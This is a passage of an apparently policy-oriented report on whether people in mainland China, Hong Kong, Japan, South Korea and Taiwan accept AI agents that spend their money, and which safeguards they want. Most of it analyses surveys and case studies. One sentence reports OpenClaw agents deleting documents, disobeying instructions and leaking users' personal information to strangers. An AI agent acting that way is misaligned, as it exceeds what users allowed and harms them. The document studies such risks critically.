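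Some people also enjoy making the decision themselves. In Accenture's Hong Kong survey, 46% wanted to stay involved in at least one part of shopping for enjoyment or emotional connection. EY found that 57% of people wanted faster service from organisations that use AI and 57% wanted lower prices, but only 25% wanted fewer decisions to make. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that people in the United States were less keen to automate a task if they thought they would lose a sense of fulfilment. A stronger refund guarantee would not persuade someone who enjoys choosing her own hotel to delegate the choice.

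### What experiments add

In a field experiment published in 2021, the economist Kohei Kawaguchi studied workers at a Japanese vending-machine business who decided which drinks to stock with advice from an algorithm. They followed the advice more readily when the algorithm had taken their own forecasts into account. The result suggests that people will hand over more of a decision if they have had a say in it, even without a veto. An agent that asked a traveller about her preferences before choosing a hotel might gain more acceptance than one that only presented its choice for approval.

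*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge et al., 2024) reports that Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI, and more important to feel connected to it, than European Americans did. This may be compatible with Sumsub's finding that 73% of people in mainland China want to approve an agent's actions, though the two seem to conflict. Ge and colleagues asked people to imagine an ideal AI, while Sumsub asked about real agents that might misuse a bank card. Chinese respondents could also value control less than European Americans do and still value it a great deal.

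Neither study measured what consumers would let an agent do with their own money. Kawaguchi's workers were spending their employer's money and had professional knowledge that most travellers lack. But the experiment has an advantage over all the surveys because it recorded what people did.

### How to ask the question better

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* is a good model for a survey in East Asia, although its participants were American. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in similar detail, five for each of nine areas of life, such as travel, health and personal finance. Each person saw one randomly chosen scenario from each area. The researchers could therefore compare how the same person felt about different tasks, which removes most of the effect of response style.

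The researchers also asked separately how much of the task people wanted to automate, how much human collaboration it needed and how far the AI should take the lead. Participants were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional tasks. They commonly wanted to hand over work but keep oversight or the final decision, which the researchers call "bounded autonomy". Accenture's results suggest this preference also exists in Hong Kong, but they don't show whether it is equally strong across the region.

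The American sample was too small to compare individual tasks precisely. With 289 people and five scenarios in each area, only about 58 people saw each scenario, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing that to five points would require about 400 people per scenario, or 2,000 in each society.

A smaller experiment could help to separate the convenience view from the assurance view. Researchers would describe the Seoul booking and ask people whether they would let an agent choose and pay. They would randomly vary whether the agent saved ten minutes or three hours, and whether the traveller could get a refund after a mistake. A larger effect from the time saved would support the convenience view, and a larger effect from the refund would support the assurance view. With 800 people in each society, half would see each version of each detail, and the difference between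 the two halves would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A second question could ask whether people would let the agent choose if they still approved the payment, to distinguish willingness to hand over the work from willingness to hand over the decision.

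## What people do when a convenient agent proves risky

Many people in mainland China, South Korea and Japan use AI tools they don't fully trust. When agents and online services in the region have caused harm or alarm, most users have kept using them. Those who stopped often did so because the product was expensive or hard to use, or because leaving had become easy. This behaviour fits the convenience view better than the assurance view, but some who stayed had few other options.

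### Using AI without trusting it

In 2026 Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with two statements about AI tools. The table shows the percentage who did.

| Statement | Mainland China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway | 79 | 69 | 55 |
| I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work | 52 | 27 | 24 |

It is often sensible to use a tool that makes mistakes, so the first row doesn't necessarily show that people ignore risk. Suppose a chatbot saves a student in Osaka ten minutes on each email she writes, but gets one email in ten wrong, and each mistake takes her 30 minutes to fix. She saves ten minutes per email and loses three on average, so she should keep using it while staying wary of mistakes. The same error rate would be unacceptable in an agent that paid for her flights.

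Habit probably plays a part too, since someone who has asked the same app for recipes all year is unlikely to weigh the risk each time. Other people have little choice. Peter Steinberger, the Austrian developer of the agent OpenClaw, told Bloomberg that at many Chinese companies "you might get fired if you don't use OpenClaw", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. An employee at such a company could agree with the first statement however much the risk bothered her.

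The gap between trust and use also appears in the United States. Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway* describes an earlier American survey in which two in three AI users reported this gap, and 29% said they trusted AI and so didn't check its work. Both figures are close to South Korea's.

China stands out more on the second statement. Its two percentages add up to 131, so at least 31% of respondents agreed with both. They may trust AI with some tasks and not with others, or they may tend to agree with any survey statement. But China leads South Korea by 25 points on the second statement and by only 10 on the first, so a general habit of agreeing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. People in China may really check less. The statement is a poor measure of checking, though, because someone who distrusts AI but is too busy to check it ought to disagree.

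Morning Consult found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini recently rose in Japan as their use grew, with each gaining 15.5 percentage points in its share of users within a year. People may have started using them because they felt safer, as the assurance view predicts, or come to trust them because nothing went wrong when they used them.

### The rush to install OpenClaw

OpenClaw is free software that connects a language model to a person's computer so the model can open files, send messages and run programs. Steinberger released it in November 2025. In early March 2026 it became a craze in mainland China, where people nicknamed it "the lobster" after its logo. Nearly 1,000 people queued at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it, according to *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026).

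Users wanted fairly modest things from OpenClaw. At an installation event in Beijing, one woman told Ruwitch that she would ask her agent for a summary of the important news at eight each day (*Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China*, 2026). Others used OpenClaw to reply to takeaway customers or translate livestreams, the Council on Foreign Relations reports.

Some agents soon deleted documents or disobeyed instructions, and others gave strangers sensitive personal information, according to users cited in The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw frenzy is testing China's AI commitment* (2026).

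Official warnings followed within days. On 10 March the national cyber emergency centre warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were weak, so an attacker who got in could easily take over the whole computer (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*). The industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts" the next day, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). The guidance included installing official updates and giving the agent as few permissions as possible. For software work, the ministry also recommended a confirmation step, in which a person approves important operations. Hong Kong's cyber emergency centre, HKCERT (2026), also issued a warning on 12 March.

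China's internet finance association went further and warned consumers against using OpenClaw at all, citing fraud (Caixin Global, *China Internet Finance Body Raises Alarm Over OpenClaw AI*, 2026). But on 22 March the emergency centre and an industry association published a guide to using it safely (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026). Several schools and the authorities for state-owned enterprises banned OpenClaw, while some city governments offered cash and free computing credits to businesses that built on it. Because the government was both encouraging and warning people, those who kept using OpenClaw were not clearly defying it.

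Enthusiasm faded quickly. By 10 March, less than a week after the craze began, people were advertising home visits to remove OpenClaw for 299 yuan (about US$44), according to City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026). These advertisements are weak evidence that large numbers of users gave up the software. Cao and Jiang, in *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*, found that one Shanghai seller had completed just over ten removals, while a Beijing programmer's installation business had taken 7,000 orders within weeks. However, many people may have removed the software themselves.

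The number of installations is better evidence. In mid-March the cybersecurity company SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the United States. By September the United States had more, according to Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*. Some of that change may have come from growth in America. And even in March, China's lead was only a lead in total numbers:

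- Mainland China: 85,000 ÷ 1,400 million people ≈ 61 per million
- United States: 48,900 ÷ 340 million people ≈ 144 per million

OpenClaw was thus more than twice as common among Americans as among Chinese people at the height of the Chinese craze. Its Chinese users were a tiny group of early adopters, so we can't infer much from them about the 37% of mainland respondents who told Sumsub they had delegated actions to an agent.

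Most explanations for the decline concern expense and difficulty. Capelouto attributes it largely to the software's complexity and the price of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. An agent can use five to 30 times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot. One user quoted in Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) said a top model cost hundreds of yuan a day, but also worried about being left behind without an OpenClaw agent. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) likewise attributes much of the craze to fear of missing out.

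The convenience view explains this well. People installed OpenClaw because they expected it to save them work, and many lost interest when it turned out to take work to use. Fear of harm may have contributed, but users encountered the inconvenience and the warnings at the same time, so it's hard to separate their effects. Some users probably moved to easier products, such as Tencent's QClaw, which people control through WeChat, or MuleRun, which Alibaba released in May with a promise to run code safely. Those who switched got both more convenience and more protection.

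South Korean employers were more cautious. City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China* reports that several large South Korean technology companies banned OpenClaw from work devices. An employee in Seoul who didn't use it may simply have been following her company's rules.

### A phone that used other companies' apps

Three months before the OpenClaw craze, Chinese consumers rushed to buy a phone with a built-in agent. On 1 December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, introduced an assistant that could operate a phone much as a user would. It came on ZTE's Nubia M153, which cost 3,499 yuan (about US$493). Doubao, the ByteDance chatbot behind the assistant, already had 172 million monthly users, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025).

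The phone's owner could ask the assistant to compare a product's prices across several shopping apps or to book a restaurant. The assistant tapped the screen like a person, so it didn't need cooperation from the companies behind the apps. ZTE sold out of the phone immediately.

Within days, people who used ByteDance's assistant to open WeChat were logged out and shown a message about an abnormal login environment. Two large banking apps also blocked the assistant, according to Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025) reports that restrictions soon spread to Alibaba's shopping and payment apps, although Tencent denied taking direct action against the phone. ByteDance then confirmed that it had reduced what the assistant could do, according to Tech Edition's *ByteDance faces growing resistance as Chinese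 apps block its AI-driven smartphone* (2025). Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) reports that the cuts affected finance, games and collecting rewards in apps.

The dispute was about possible harm, since nobody had shown that the assistant had emptied an account. A bank has good reason to worry about software that imitates its customers. A shopping platform also has a commercial reason to object, because an agent that buys the cheapest product doesn't look at advertisements. The platforms appear to have acted before regulators. A source familiar with the matter denied media reports that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025).

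The first blocks didn't put consumers off. *Doubao AI Phone Becomes Unexpected Hit in China* (Zhu, 2025) reports that resale prices for the phone were still rising a week later, on 11 December. The high prices show that demand exceeded a small supply, but not how many owners gave the assistant access to their money. Some buyers wanted a novelty. An article in Lawfare, for example, quotes a friend of the author in Beijing who boasted of getting hold of the phone.

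The Doubao phone is weak evidence about what users would choose, because other companies made the decision for them. Owners could not have the assistant pay through Alipay, even if they thought it was worth the risk. The phone is better evidence for the state-led view, in which platforms set the limits on what users can delegate.

### South Korean customers after two data breaches

Breaches of customer data at two of South Korea's largest consumer businesses in 2025 show what people do after a company they rely on has exposed them to harm, although neither breach involved an AI agent.

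The first was at SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, where hackers stole customers' SIM data from the company's servers. The Asia Business Daily's *Over 160,000 Leave SK Telecom During Penalty Waiver Period* reports that 835,214 customers left for other carriers between the attack in April and 14 July, a net loss of 601,376 after subtracting those who joined. Daum's *SKT's operating profit plummets 37% on year in Q2 after data breach* gives the company's own figure for the net loss as 720,000, perhaps because the two counts treated budget carriers differently. The 835,214 who left were about 3.5% of the roughly 24 million people on SK Telecom's network, and some would have left anyway.

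The timing of the departures is more revealing. On 4 July a government investigation found SK Telecom liable, and the company agreed to waive its fees for ending a contract early, according to The Korea Times' *SKT to exempt early termination fees over customer data breach* (2025). By then the exodus had slowed. On some days more people were joining than leaving, as the Asia Business Daily's *'SKT Penalty Waiver' Sparks Weekend Overheating* reports. Customers had until 14 July to leave without paying, and 166,441 did so. The average rates, counting from 19 April, were:

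- Before the waiver: (835,214 − 166,441) ÷ 77 days ≈ 8,700 a day
- During the waiver: 166,441 ÷ 10 days ≈ 16,600 a day

A quarter of those who left during the waiver, 42,027 people, did so on the last day. Many had presumably wanted to leave for some time, or were at least willing to, and acted because they were about to lose the chance to do it for free, probably not because they had become more afraid of hackers. Some may have just wanted a cheaper phone, since rival carriers were also offering subsidies. Either way, the number of people who stayed before July was a poor measure of how many were content with the risk.

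To keep customers, SK Telecom also halved everyone's bill for August and added 50 gigabytes of data a month until the end of the year. Switching carriers didn't guarantee safety. CX Today's *South Korean Telcos Battle It Out For Customers After Data Leaks* reports that half of the customers who left during the waiver went to KT, which later had its own data leak, and that SK Telecom then tried to win KT's customers.

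The second breach was at Coupang, South Korea's dominant online retailer, which disclosed in late November that it had exposed the personal information of 33.7 million customers. Daily users of its app rose at first, reaching a record 17.99 million two days after the announcement, as No Kyung-min (2025) reports in *No mass exit*. Many of them may have opened the app to change a password or remove a card. The tracking company IGAWorks recorded these weekly figures.

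| Week | Weekly users (million) | Change from late November |
|---|---|---|
| 24–30 November 2025 (week of the disclosure) | 27.84 | – |
| Early December 2025 | 29.08 | +4.4% |
| 22–28 December 2025 | 26.69 | −4.2% |
| 9–15 March 2026 | 28.28 | +1.6% |

The first and third figures come from the Asia Business Daily's *Can Foreign Companies Be Trusted?*, and the others from Financial News' *Signs of Normalization After Data Leak Incident* (2026). Financial News describes the March figure as 2.8% below its level just after the leak. That makes the recovery look incomplete because the baseline is the week when worried customers were checking their accounts. Coupang had slightly more users in March than in the week of the disclosure.

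People complained but kept using Coupang, much as the convenience view predicts. The Asia Business Daily's *Annoyed but Too Convenient to Quit* attributes this mainly to Coupang's fast delivery and membership scheme, which no rival could fully replace, and partly to a voucher worth 50,000 won. Customers did try other shops, and the grocery service Kurly reached a record 4.49 million monthly users, but many of its new customers evidently kept using Coupang as well.

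Coupang still made a net loss of US$266 million in the first quarter of 2026, although revenue rose by 8%, according to Inside Retail's *How South Korea's e-commerce giant Coupang is paying for a data disaster* (2026). The privacy regulator also acted as a check on the company, fining it about 625 billion won in June 2026, as Woo (2026) reports in *S. Korea: Coupang hit with 623 billion won fine*.

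An agent could become as hard to leave as Coupang. After a year, it might have stored a traveller's favourite airlines, her passport number and the hotels she disliked, and she would have to give all that to its replacement. But people may react more strongly to harm from an agent than to a data breach, because switching off an agent that has made a wrongful payment would prevent another, whereas leaving Coupang couldn't undo the leak of an address.

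### Driver assistance in China

Drivers in China have already had to decide how far to trust driver-assistance systems with their safety. In March 2025 three people died on an expressway in Anhui when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier, seconds after its driver-assistance system had warned of an obstacle and the driver had taken over. The following month the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what such systems can do in their marketing. The crash did not seem to do lasting damage to demand for Xiaomi's cars. In June the company reported about 289,000 orders for its next model in the first hour of sales. But people buy cars for many reasons, and order numbers don't show how often drivers use driver assistance.

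China Daily's *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap* (2026) reports that 94% of Chinese road users in an Economist Enterprise survey still felt safe in their everyday travel, 80 points above the industry professionals' assessment. The brake manufacturer Brembo supported the survey, and the question covered all travel, including on foot or by bus. Across the ten markets surveyed, two-thirds of professionals thought some carmakers' advertising overstated what driver assistance could do.

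Rules on advertising are a safeguard drivers can easily accept because they don't slow anyone down. They may also help people judge a system better before buying it. But support for these rules doesn't show whether the same drivers would accept a car that made them confirm each lane change, which would be closer to an agent that asked before each payment.

### What privacy is worth in yuan

Experiments, unlike usage figures, can measure how much people would give up for protection. The economist Huan Tang worked with a Chinese online lender that randomly varied what loan applicants had to disclose and what the loan would cost. More applicants finished their applications when the lender asked for less information.

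Because the cost of the loan also varied, Tang could estimate how much money applicants would give up to keep information private. If dropping a question persuades as many people to finish the application as making the loan 200 yuan cheaper, then the average applicant values keeping the answer private at about 200 yuan. Tang estimated that borrowers valued keeping a social-media account and an employer's contact details private at a little over US$30 in total, or about 70% of an average day's pay. That is a substantial sum for people who needed a loan, and it is hard to reconcile with Robin Li's claim that Chinese people readily trade away their privacy. Some borrowers may have worried less about privacy itself than about the lender phoning their boss if they missed a payment.

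*The Data Privacy Paradox and Digital Demand* (2021), by Long Chen, Yadong Huang and colleagues, is more favourable to Li. The researchers surveyed Alipay users about privacy and compared the answers with how many small programs inside the app the same people had allowed to use their data. More worried users had authorised just as many programs as less worried ones, and they also tended to benefit more from them. The researchers suggested that using digital services may itself make people more concerned about privacy, though the study was not an experiment and can't establish this.

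The two results are compatible, since people may well care about privacy and still give it up for a service they value more. Alipay users got something useful each time they shared data, and Tang's applicants could weigh the extra information a loan required against what it offered them.

### How far the behaviour supports the convenience view

The evidence fits the convenience view better overall. Coupang's customers came back within four months, OpenClaw's users left mainly over cost and effort, and the Alipay users most worried about privacy shared as much data as anyone else. If the strong form of the assurance view were right and people delegated only when they felt protected, use should have fallen further after harm and stayed low until protection improved.

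SK Telecom's recovery before July is weak evidence for the assurance view. It came after the company had replaced customers' SIM cards, but the government had stopped the company from signing up new customers during the replacement, so arrivals would probably have risen afterwards whatever people thought about safety. Tang's experiment is better evidence, because applicants turned down something they wanted because it exposed them to more risk, before any harm had happened.

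This suggests that keeping a service is a different decision from giving it new powers. The Korean figures show that people seldom abandon a service they already depend on, but not whether someone whose agent had lost NT$30,000 of her money would give it her card again. She might keep using it to search for hotels but go back to paying for them herself, and a count of weekly users would not reflect the change. A regulator could ask agent companies to report how many customers withdraw payment permission after a disputed purchase, and how many restore it after a refund.

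Officials also can't rely on customers to punish a careless provider by leaving. If customers could move their saved preferences and permissions to another agent without paying a fee, more of them would leave after a serious failure, and staying would be better evidence that the rest accepted the risk.

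## Which safeguards people support, and at what cost to them

Large majorities in East Asia favour nearly every safeguard pollsters have asked about. But pollsters seldom mentioned that a safeguard might take time or raise prices, so the answers are better evidence of which safeguards people like than of what delays or higher prices they would accept.

The table shows percentages for each society. The figures on disclosure come from Ipsos, those on regulation from Gillespie and colleagues, and the rest from companies that sell related services. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

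| Safeguard | What people said | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | They favour it | 86 | – | 68 | 84 | – |
| Regulation in general | AI regulation is needed | 63 | – | 57–86 | 57–86 | – |
| Human approval | They want to approve an agent's actions first | 73 | 78 | – | – | – |
| Approval plus a budget or other limits | They would let an agent choose a purchase on these terms | – | 36 | – | – | 57 |
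| Verified identity | A "verified agent" label would make them more comfortable | 82 | 74 | – | – | – |
| Access to a person | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Liability | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Government and academic pollsters in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan don't appear to have asked about safeguards for AI agents. For Japan and South Korea, the table only has figures on AI in general.

### Disclosure

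Ipsos's results on disclosure come from an online survey of 23,532 adults in 32 countries, which ran from 20 March to 3 April 2026, according to Malay Mail (2026). Support was 18 points lower in Japan than in mainland China, but this probably reflects the general reluctance of people in Japan to agree with survey statements. A rough correction is to subtract each country's average score for excitement and nervousness about AI from its support for disclosure:

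- Mainland China: 86 − 62 = 24
- South Korea: 84 − 57 = 27
- Japan: 68 − 39 = 29

The correction may be too large, because support already above 80% has little room to rise. But with it, there is no good reason to think Japan is the least interested of the three.

Once corrected for how Japanese respondents tend to answer surveys, the figures no longer fit the state-led view, in which people mostly want the safeguards they already have. The uncorrected figures would fit it. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has required companies to tell users about generative AI since January 2026, while Japan has no general duty of this kind.

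Disclosure takes almost none of the user's time, so people can sincerely support it without thinking hard about what they would give up. Businesses have more to lose. In an Adobe survey reported in Tech Edition's *Asia Pacific consumers show interest in AI agents*, 38% of consumers said they would stop dealing with a company if they expected a person and discovered they were talking to AI, though 47% didn't care whether a company used AI as long as it met their needs. These figures are averages for the Asia-Pacific region, including India and Australia, so they are only a rough guide to any of the five publics.

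People asked whether AI agents should identify themselves as machines probably imagine receiving the agent's message. A traveller from Taipei may want to know whether a machine answered her complaint, but she may be less keen for her own agent to identify itself to a hotel that ignores messages from machines.

### Regulation in general

Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether they wanted regulation and whether they thought the current rules were enough. They surveyed 48,340 people, 1,001 to 1,098 in each country, and matched each sample to national figures for age, gender and region. The Chinese sample covered only the mainland. Each person answered about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in human resources, so none of the answers is specifically about agents.

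In mainland China, 63% thought regulation was needed. The shares in Japan and South Korea were between 57% and 86%, the range for every country in the study except India.

To find out whether people thought the current rules were enough, the researchers asked about four statements: that regulation was adequate, that the law helped make AI safe, that processes to protect against problems were sufficient, and that there were enough safeguards for the respondent to feel comfortable. The table combines the answers.

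| Present rules are enough | Agree (%) | Neutral (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 69 | 17 | 14 |
| South Korea | 37 | 25 | 38 |
| Japan | 23 | 27 | 50 |

In China, 63% of respondents wanted regulation and 69% were satisfied, so at least about a third must have been in both groups. They may just have been endorsing the rules China already had. Far fewer people were satisfied in Japan, so those who wanted regulation there are much more likely to have wanted something new.

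However, Gillespie and colleagues report that only 49% of people in China were aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI, and fewer than 17% in both Japan and South Korea. At least 20% of the Chinese respondents therefore thought the safeguards were sufficient without knowing of any such rules. Their answers are better evidence of how protected they felt than of how good they thought the law was.

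The Chinese respondents were also unusually well educated, with 76% holding a university degree, compared with fewer than one in five people nationally. Across all 47 countries, 69% of high earners thought the current rules were enough, compared with 28% of low earners, and high earners were less likely to want regulation. Since graduates tend to earn more, the survey probably overstates how satisfied people in China are with the rules and understates how many want regulation.

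The Japanese and South Korean figures may be out of date. The survey ended in January 2025, before Japan passed its AI law and a year before South Korea's took effect. South Koreans' average satisfaction rating had already risen from 3.4 out of 7 in 2022 to 4.0 in the latest survey, while Japan's rose only from 3.3 to 3.5.

### Approval, spending limits and access to a person

Sumsub's question about approving an agent's actions didn't mention how often the agent would ask. Accenture's results for Hong Kong are better evidence of whether people accept the effort of approving, because most of those willing to let an agent choose a purchase rejected the version in which it would pay without their approval. If respondents understood autonomous purchasing as Accenture defines it, both versions included a spending limit and differed mainly in whether the user approved the payment.

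This supports the assurance view and suggests that a spending limit alone would not satisfy most people in Hong Kong. Limits may still matter to them, but nobody asked whether they would accept approval without one. Nor did anyone ask the 57% in Taiwan who told Mastercard they would let an agent buy within their budget after they confirmed.

Experience may make some people more accepting of autonomous agents. Marketing-Interactive reports that 26% of Accenture's Hong Kong respondents said a successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable with one, as the convenience view predicts. But they would still expect data protection, adjustable permissions, an instant override and clear recourse if something went wrong.

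The nearest evidence on access to a person comes from surveys that cover more than East Asia. Adobe found that the ability to switch to a human at any time was the most important reassurance for people using AI agents, but only 26% of its Asia-Pacific consumers cited it, according to Tech Edition. Clear labelling came next, at 24%. In the 47-country study, 84% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if a human could correct, override or challenge it.

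The surveys covered different people and different kinds of AI, but the way the questions were asked probably explains much of the gap between 26% and 84%. Adobe asked which reassurance mattered most, whereas Gillespie and colleagues let people agree with every item on a list. A company could cite the 26% to argue that few customers want a human, and a consumer group could cite the 84% to argue that nearly all of them do.

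### Verified identity and liability

A label for verified agents was more popular than approval in mainland China, by 82% to 73%, but less popular in Hong Kong, where 74% favored the label and 78% favored approval. The mainland result fits the convenience view a little better, since a label takes no time. But Sumsub asked whether the label would make people more comfortable, which is easier to agree with than a statement that they want a safeguard.

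A label could also make people too comfortable. It would tell the traveller who was behind an agent and might protect her from a fake one, but a verified agent could still book her flight for the wrong month. Gillespie and colleagues asked about eight kinds of assurance, and the least popular was the one closest to Sumsub's product, a check by an independent third party. Across the 47 countries, 74% said it would make them more willing to trust an AI system, compared with 82% to 86% for the others.

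Another of the assurances, at 82%, was clarity about who is accountable if something goes wrong. That isn't the same as support for making companies pay, since a law that charged the traveller for every mistake would also make accountability clear. There is no figure for any of the five societies on whether people think the user, the agent's provider or the card company should bear a loss, although this may matter more to them than any other safeguard.

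### Why support for a free safeguard says little

If a poll doesn't mention how long a safeguard takes, it can show equal support in two places where people would accept different delays. Suppose that in each of two cities, 80% of people favour a check before each payment. In the first city, 50% would accept a delay of at most five seconds and another 30% would accept up to 30 seconds. In the second, those shares are 10% and 70%. If the check takes 20 seconds, support falls to 30% in the first city and 70% in the second.

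People also have little reason to reject a free safeguard, which may be why seven of the eight assurances in the 47-country study were within four points of one another. A government that can afford only one of the seven can't tell from these results which to choose.

People may also work around a rule they supported in a poll. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees were more likely to break their organisation's rules on AI, for instance by uploading sensitive company information, if it had banned generative AI (67%) than if it had no policy (33%). The bans didn't stop most employees who worked under them, though they may not have caused the higher rate, since organisations may ban AI because staff have already misused it.

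South Korea has already tried a time-consuming safeguard for online shopping. Shoppers who paid 300,000 won or more by card had to use an accredited certificate, a digital identity file that had to be renewed every year and often required extra security software. They complained about it for years. In 2014 President Park Geun-hye blamed the certificate for preventing Chinese fans of a television drama from buying the heroine's coat, and regulators soon dropped the requirement for card purchases. The certificates lost their special legal status in 2020. Many people then proved their identity with a PIN or fingerprint on their phones, so they had apparently objected more to the inconvenience of the certificate than to having their identity verified.

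### How a conjoint experiment measures the trade-off

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between products that differ in several features at once. Researchers vary the features at random and estimate how much each one affects the choice. Unlike an ordinary poll, the experiment makes people accept a drawback in one feature to get a benefit in another.

For example, researchers could show each of 1,000 people in Taiwan four pairs of AI travel agents and ask which agent in each pair they would use for a trip to Seoul. One agent might ask before each payment and give refunds, but cost NT$200 and take 25 minutes of the traveller's time. The other might be free and quick but offer neither protection. The results in this table are invented.

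| Feature | First version | Chosen (%) | Second version | Chosen (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Asks before each payment | 54 | Doesn't ask | 46 | 8 |
| Refund | Refunds wrongful payments | 58 | No refund | 42 | 16 |
| Traveller's time | 5 minutes | 60 | 25 minutes | 40 | 20 |
| Price per trip | Free | 60 | NT$200 | 40 | 20 |

If a feature made no difference, people would choose each version 50% of the time. Here, an extra 20 minutes costs an agent 20 points, or one point per minute, and an extra NT$200 also costs it 20 points, or one point per NT$10. The value of each protection is therefore:

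- Approval: 8 points, equal to about 8 minutes or NT$80 a trip
- Refund: 16 points, equal to about 16 minutes or NT$160 a trip

Because the traveller's time is a separate feature, the eight points reflect how much people value control, apart from the time it takes. An agent that asked for approval of every payment would still be more popular than one that didn't if the approvals took three minutes a trip, but less popular if they took 12. These are averages, so a few people might refuse any agent that didn't ask, while everyone else hardly cared.

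These choices are hypothetical, but the method can predict real ones. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared survey experiments with actual Swiss votes on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. A conjoint design with paired choices produced estimates of how immigrants' characteristics affected decisions that were close to the effects in the real votes.

No published conjoint experiment appears to have tested safeguards on agents in any of the five societies. Yusaku Horiuchi, Daniel Smith and Yamamoto have used the method to study Japan's 2014 election. They randomly combined policies from the parties' manifestos and asked people to choose between the resulting packages. Voters' preferences on particular policies differed in important ways from what politicians and the media had inferred from the election result. An agent's popularity would likewise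 be poor evidence that its users liked every one of its settings.

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, volunteers around the world made about 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. A group of countries that included Japan and Taiwan showed a weaker preference for saving younger people over older ones. The volunteers didn't have to give up any time or money for the protection they chose.

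The Chinese lending experiment, in which applicants gave up cheaper credit to keep information private, remains the best regional evidence of what people will pay for protection. A company that runs an agent could run a similar test by offering refund cover at randomly chosen prices and counting how many customers buy it.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to click through repeated requests without reading them. Nearly every request an agent makes is harmless, so reading them all carefully almost never catches a problem. After a few weeks, a user may approve a payment as automatically as she accepts cookies on a website.

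Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command at a rate of only about one in seven, which is the most direct evidence about agents. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues similarly found in 2012 that only 17% of their participants paid attention to the permissions an Android app requested when they installed it.

There is no comparable test from East Asia. The closest evidence is that 78% of employees in mainland China told Gillespie and colleagues they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, compared with 66% across all 47 countries. These figures are a reason to doubt that the 73% of people on the mainland who want to approve an agent's actions would read every request. They don't show that most employees never check, because the 66% includes 24% who had relied on unevaluated output only rarely.

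A government that wants confirmation steps to work should therefore make them rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent makes 100 payments a year for the traveller, 90 averaging NT$300 and 10 averaging NT$9,000. The small payments total NT$27,000 and the large ones NT$90,000. If the agent asks for confirmation only on the large payments, it makes 90% fewer requests than if it asked about every payment, but the requests still cover 77% of the money spent.

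This could protect her better than asking every time. She checks about NT$17,600 of spending if she reads 15% of 100 requests, but NT$45,000 if she reads half of 10. The gain depends on how much more carefully she reads when the agent asks less often. A company could measure that by occasionally inserting a harmless fake error.

A threshold also gives thieves a reason to split one large payment into many small ones. The agent would also need a limit on total spending, and the traveller would need a refund for small payments that went wrong. Spending limits and liability rules can make it safe to use fewer confirmation steps, even if people in Hong Kong would not accept a limit as a full substitute for approval.

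A rule that requires approval based only on price would let the agent send out a passport number without asking, so some actions should require approval whatever they cost.

### How firm the evidence is for each safeguard

Evidence of support is firmer when it covers several societies, concerns agents, comes from a sponsor with nothing to sell, and shows that people would give something up for the safeguard. None of the safeguards meets all four conditions. From the firmest evidence to the weakest, a reasonable ranking is:

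1. Disclosure. There are clear majorities in three societies, and because disclosure costs users so little, it matters less that Ipsos didn't mention a cost.
2. Human approval. The evidence covers fewer places and comes from companies, but it concerns agents, and people in Hong Kong seem willing to give up some convenience for it.
3. Regulation in general. The case for new rules is fairly strong in Japan, less clear in South Korea and weak in mainland China. The answers don't show which rules people want.
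4. Verified identity. The support is high, but it comes from one survey by a company that sells verification.
5. Spending limits. The surveys in Hong Kong and Taiwan asked about them only in combination with other conditions.
6. Access to a person. The figures are averages for much larger areas.
7. Liability. People want to know who is accountable, but there is no evidence on who they think should pay.

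This ranking is of the evidence, so a safeguard near the bottom could still be very popular. For example, under both the convenience view and the assurance view, people would support making companies pay for an agent's mistakes. A pollster could test this by asking people to choose between an agent that refunds any wrongful payment and one that costs NT$50 less per trip but gives no such refunds.

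## Whether trust in institutions replaces the demand for safeguards

The five publics trust their institutions to very different degrees, but it isn't clear that this affects how many safeguards they want. People in mainland China are about twice as likely as South Koreans to trust companies with their personal data, yet almost equally likely to want companies to disclose their use of AI. Trust may have more influence on the kind of safeguard people prefer. In Hong Kong, where trust in the courts has fallen, people seem to lean towards checks they can operate themselves.

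### Two ways trust could work

Trust in institutions could either replace the demand for safeguards or strengthen it. Suppose the government in Taipei proposes a law that would make AI agent companies refund wrongful payments. Someone who trusts officials might see little need for the law because she assumes they already keep dangerous agents off the market. Or she might support it because she expects officials to enforce it, while her brother, who trusts nobody in government, dismisses it because he expects them not to.

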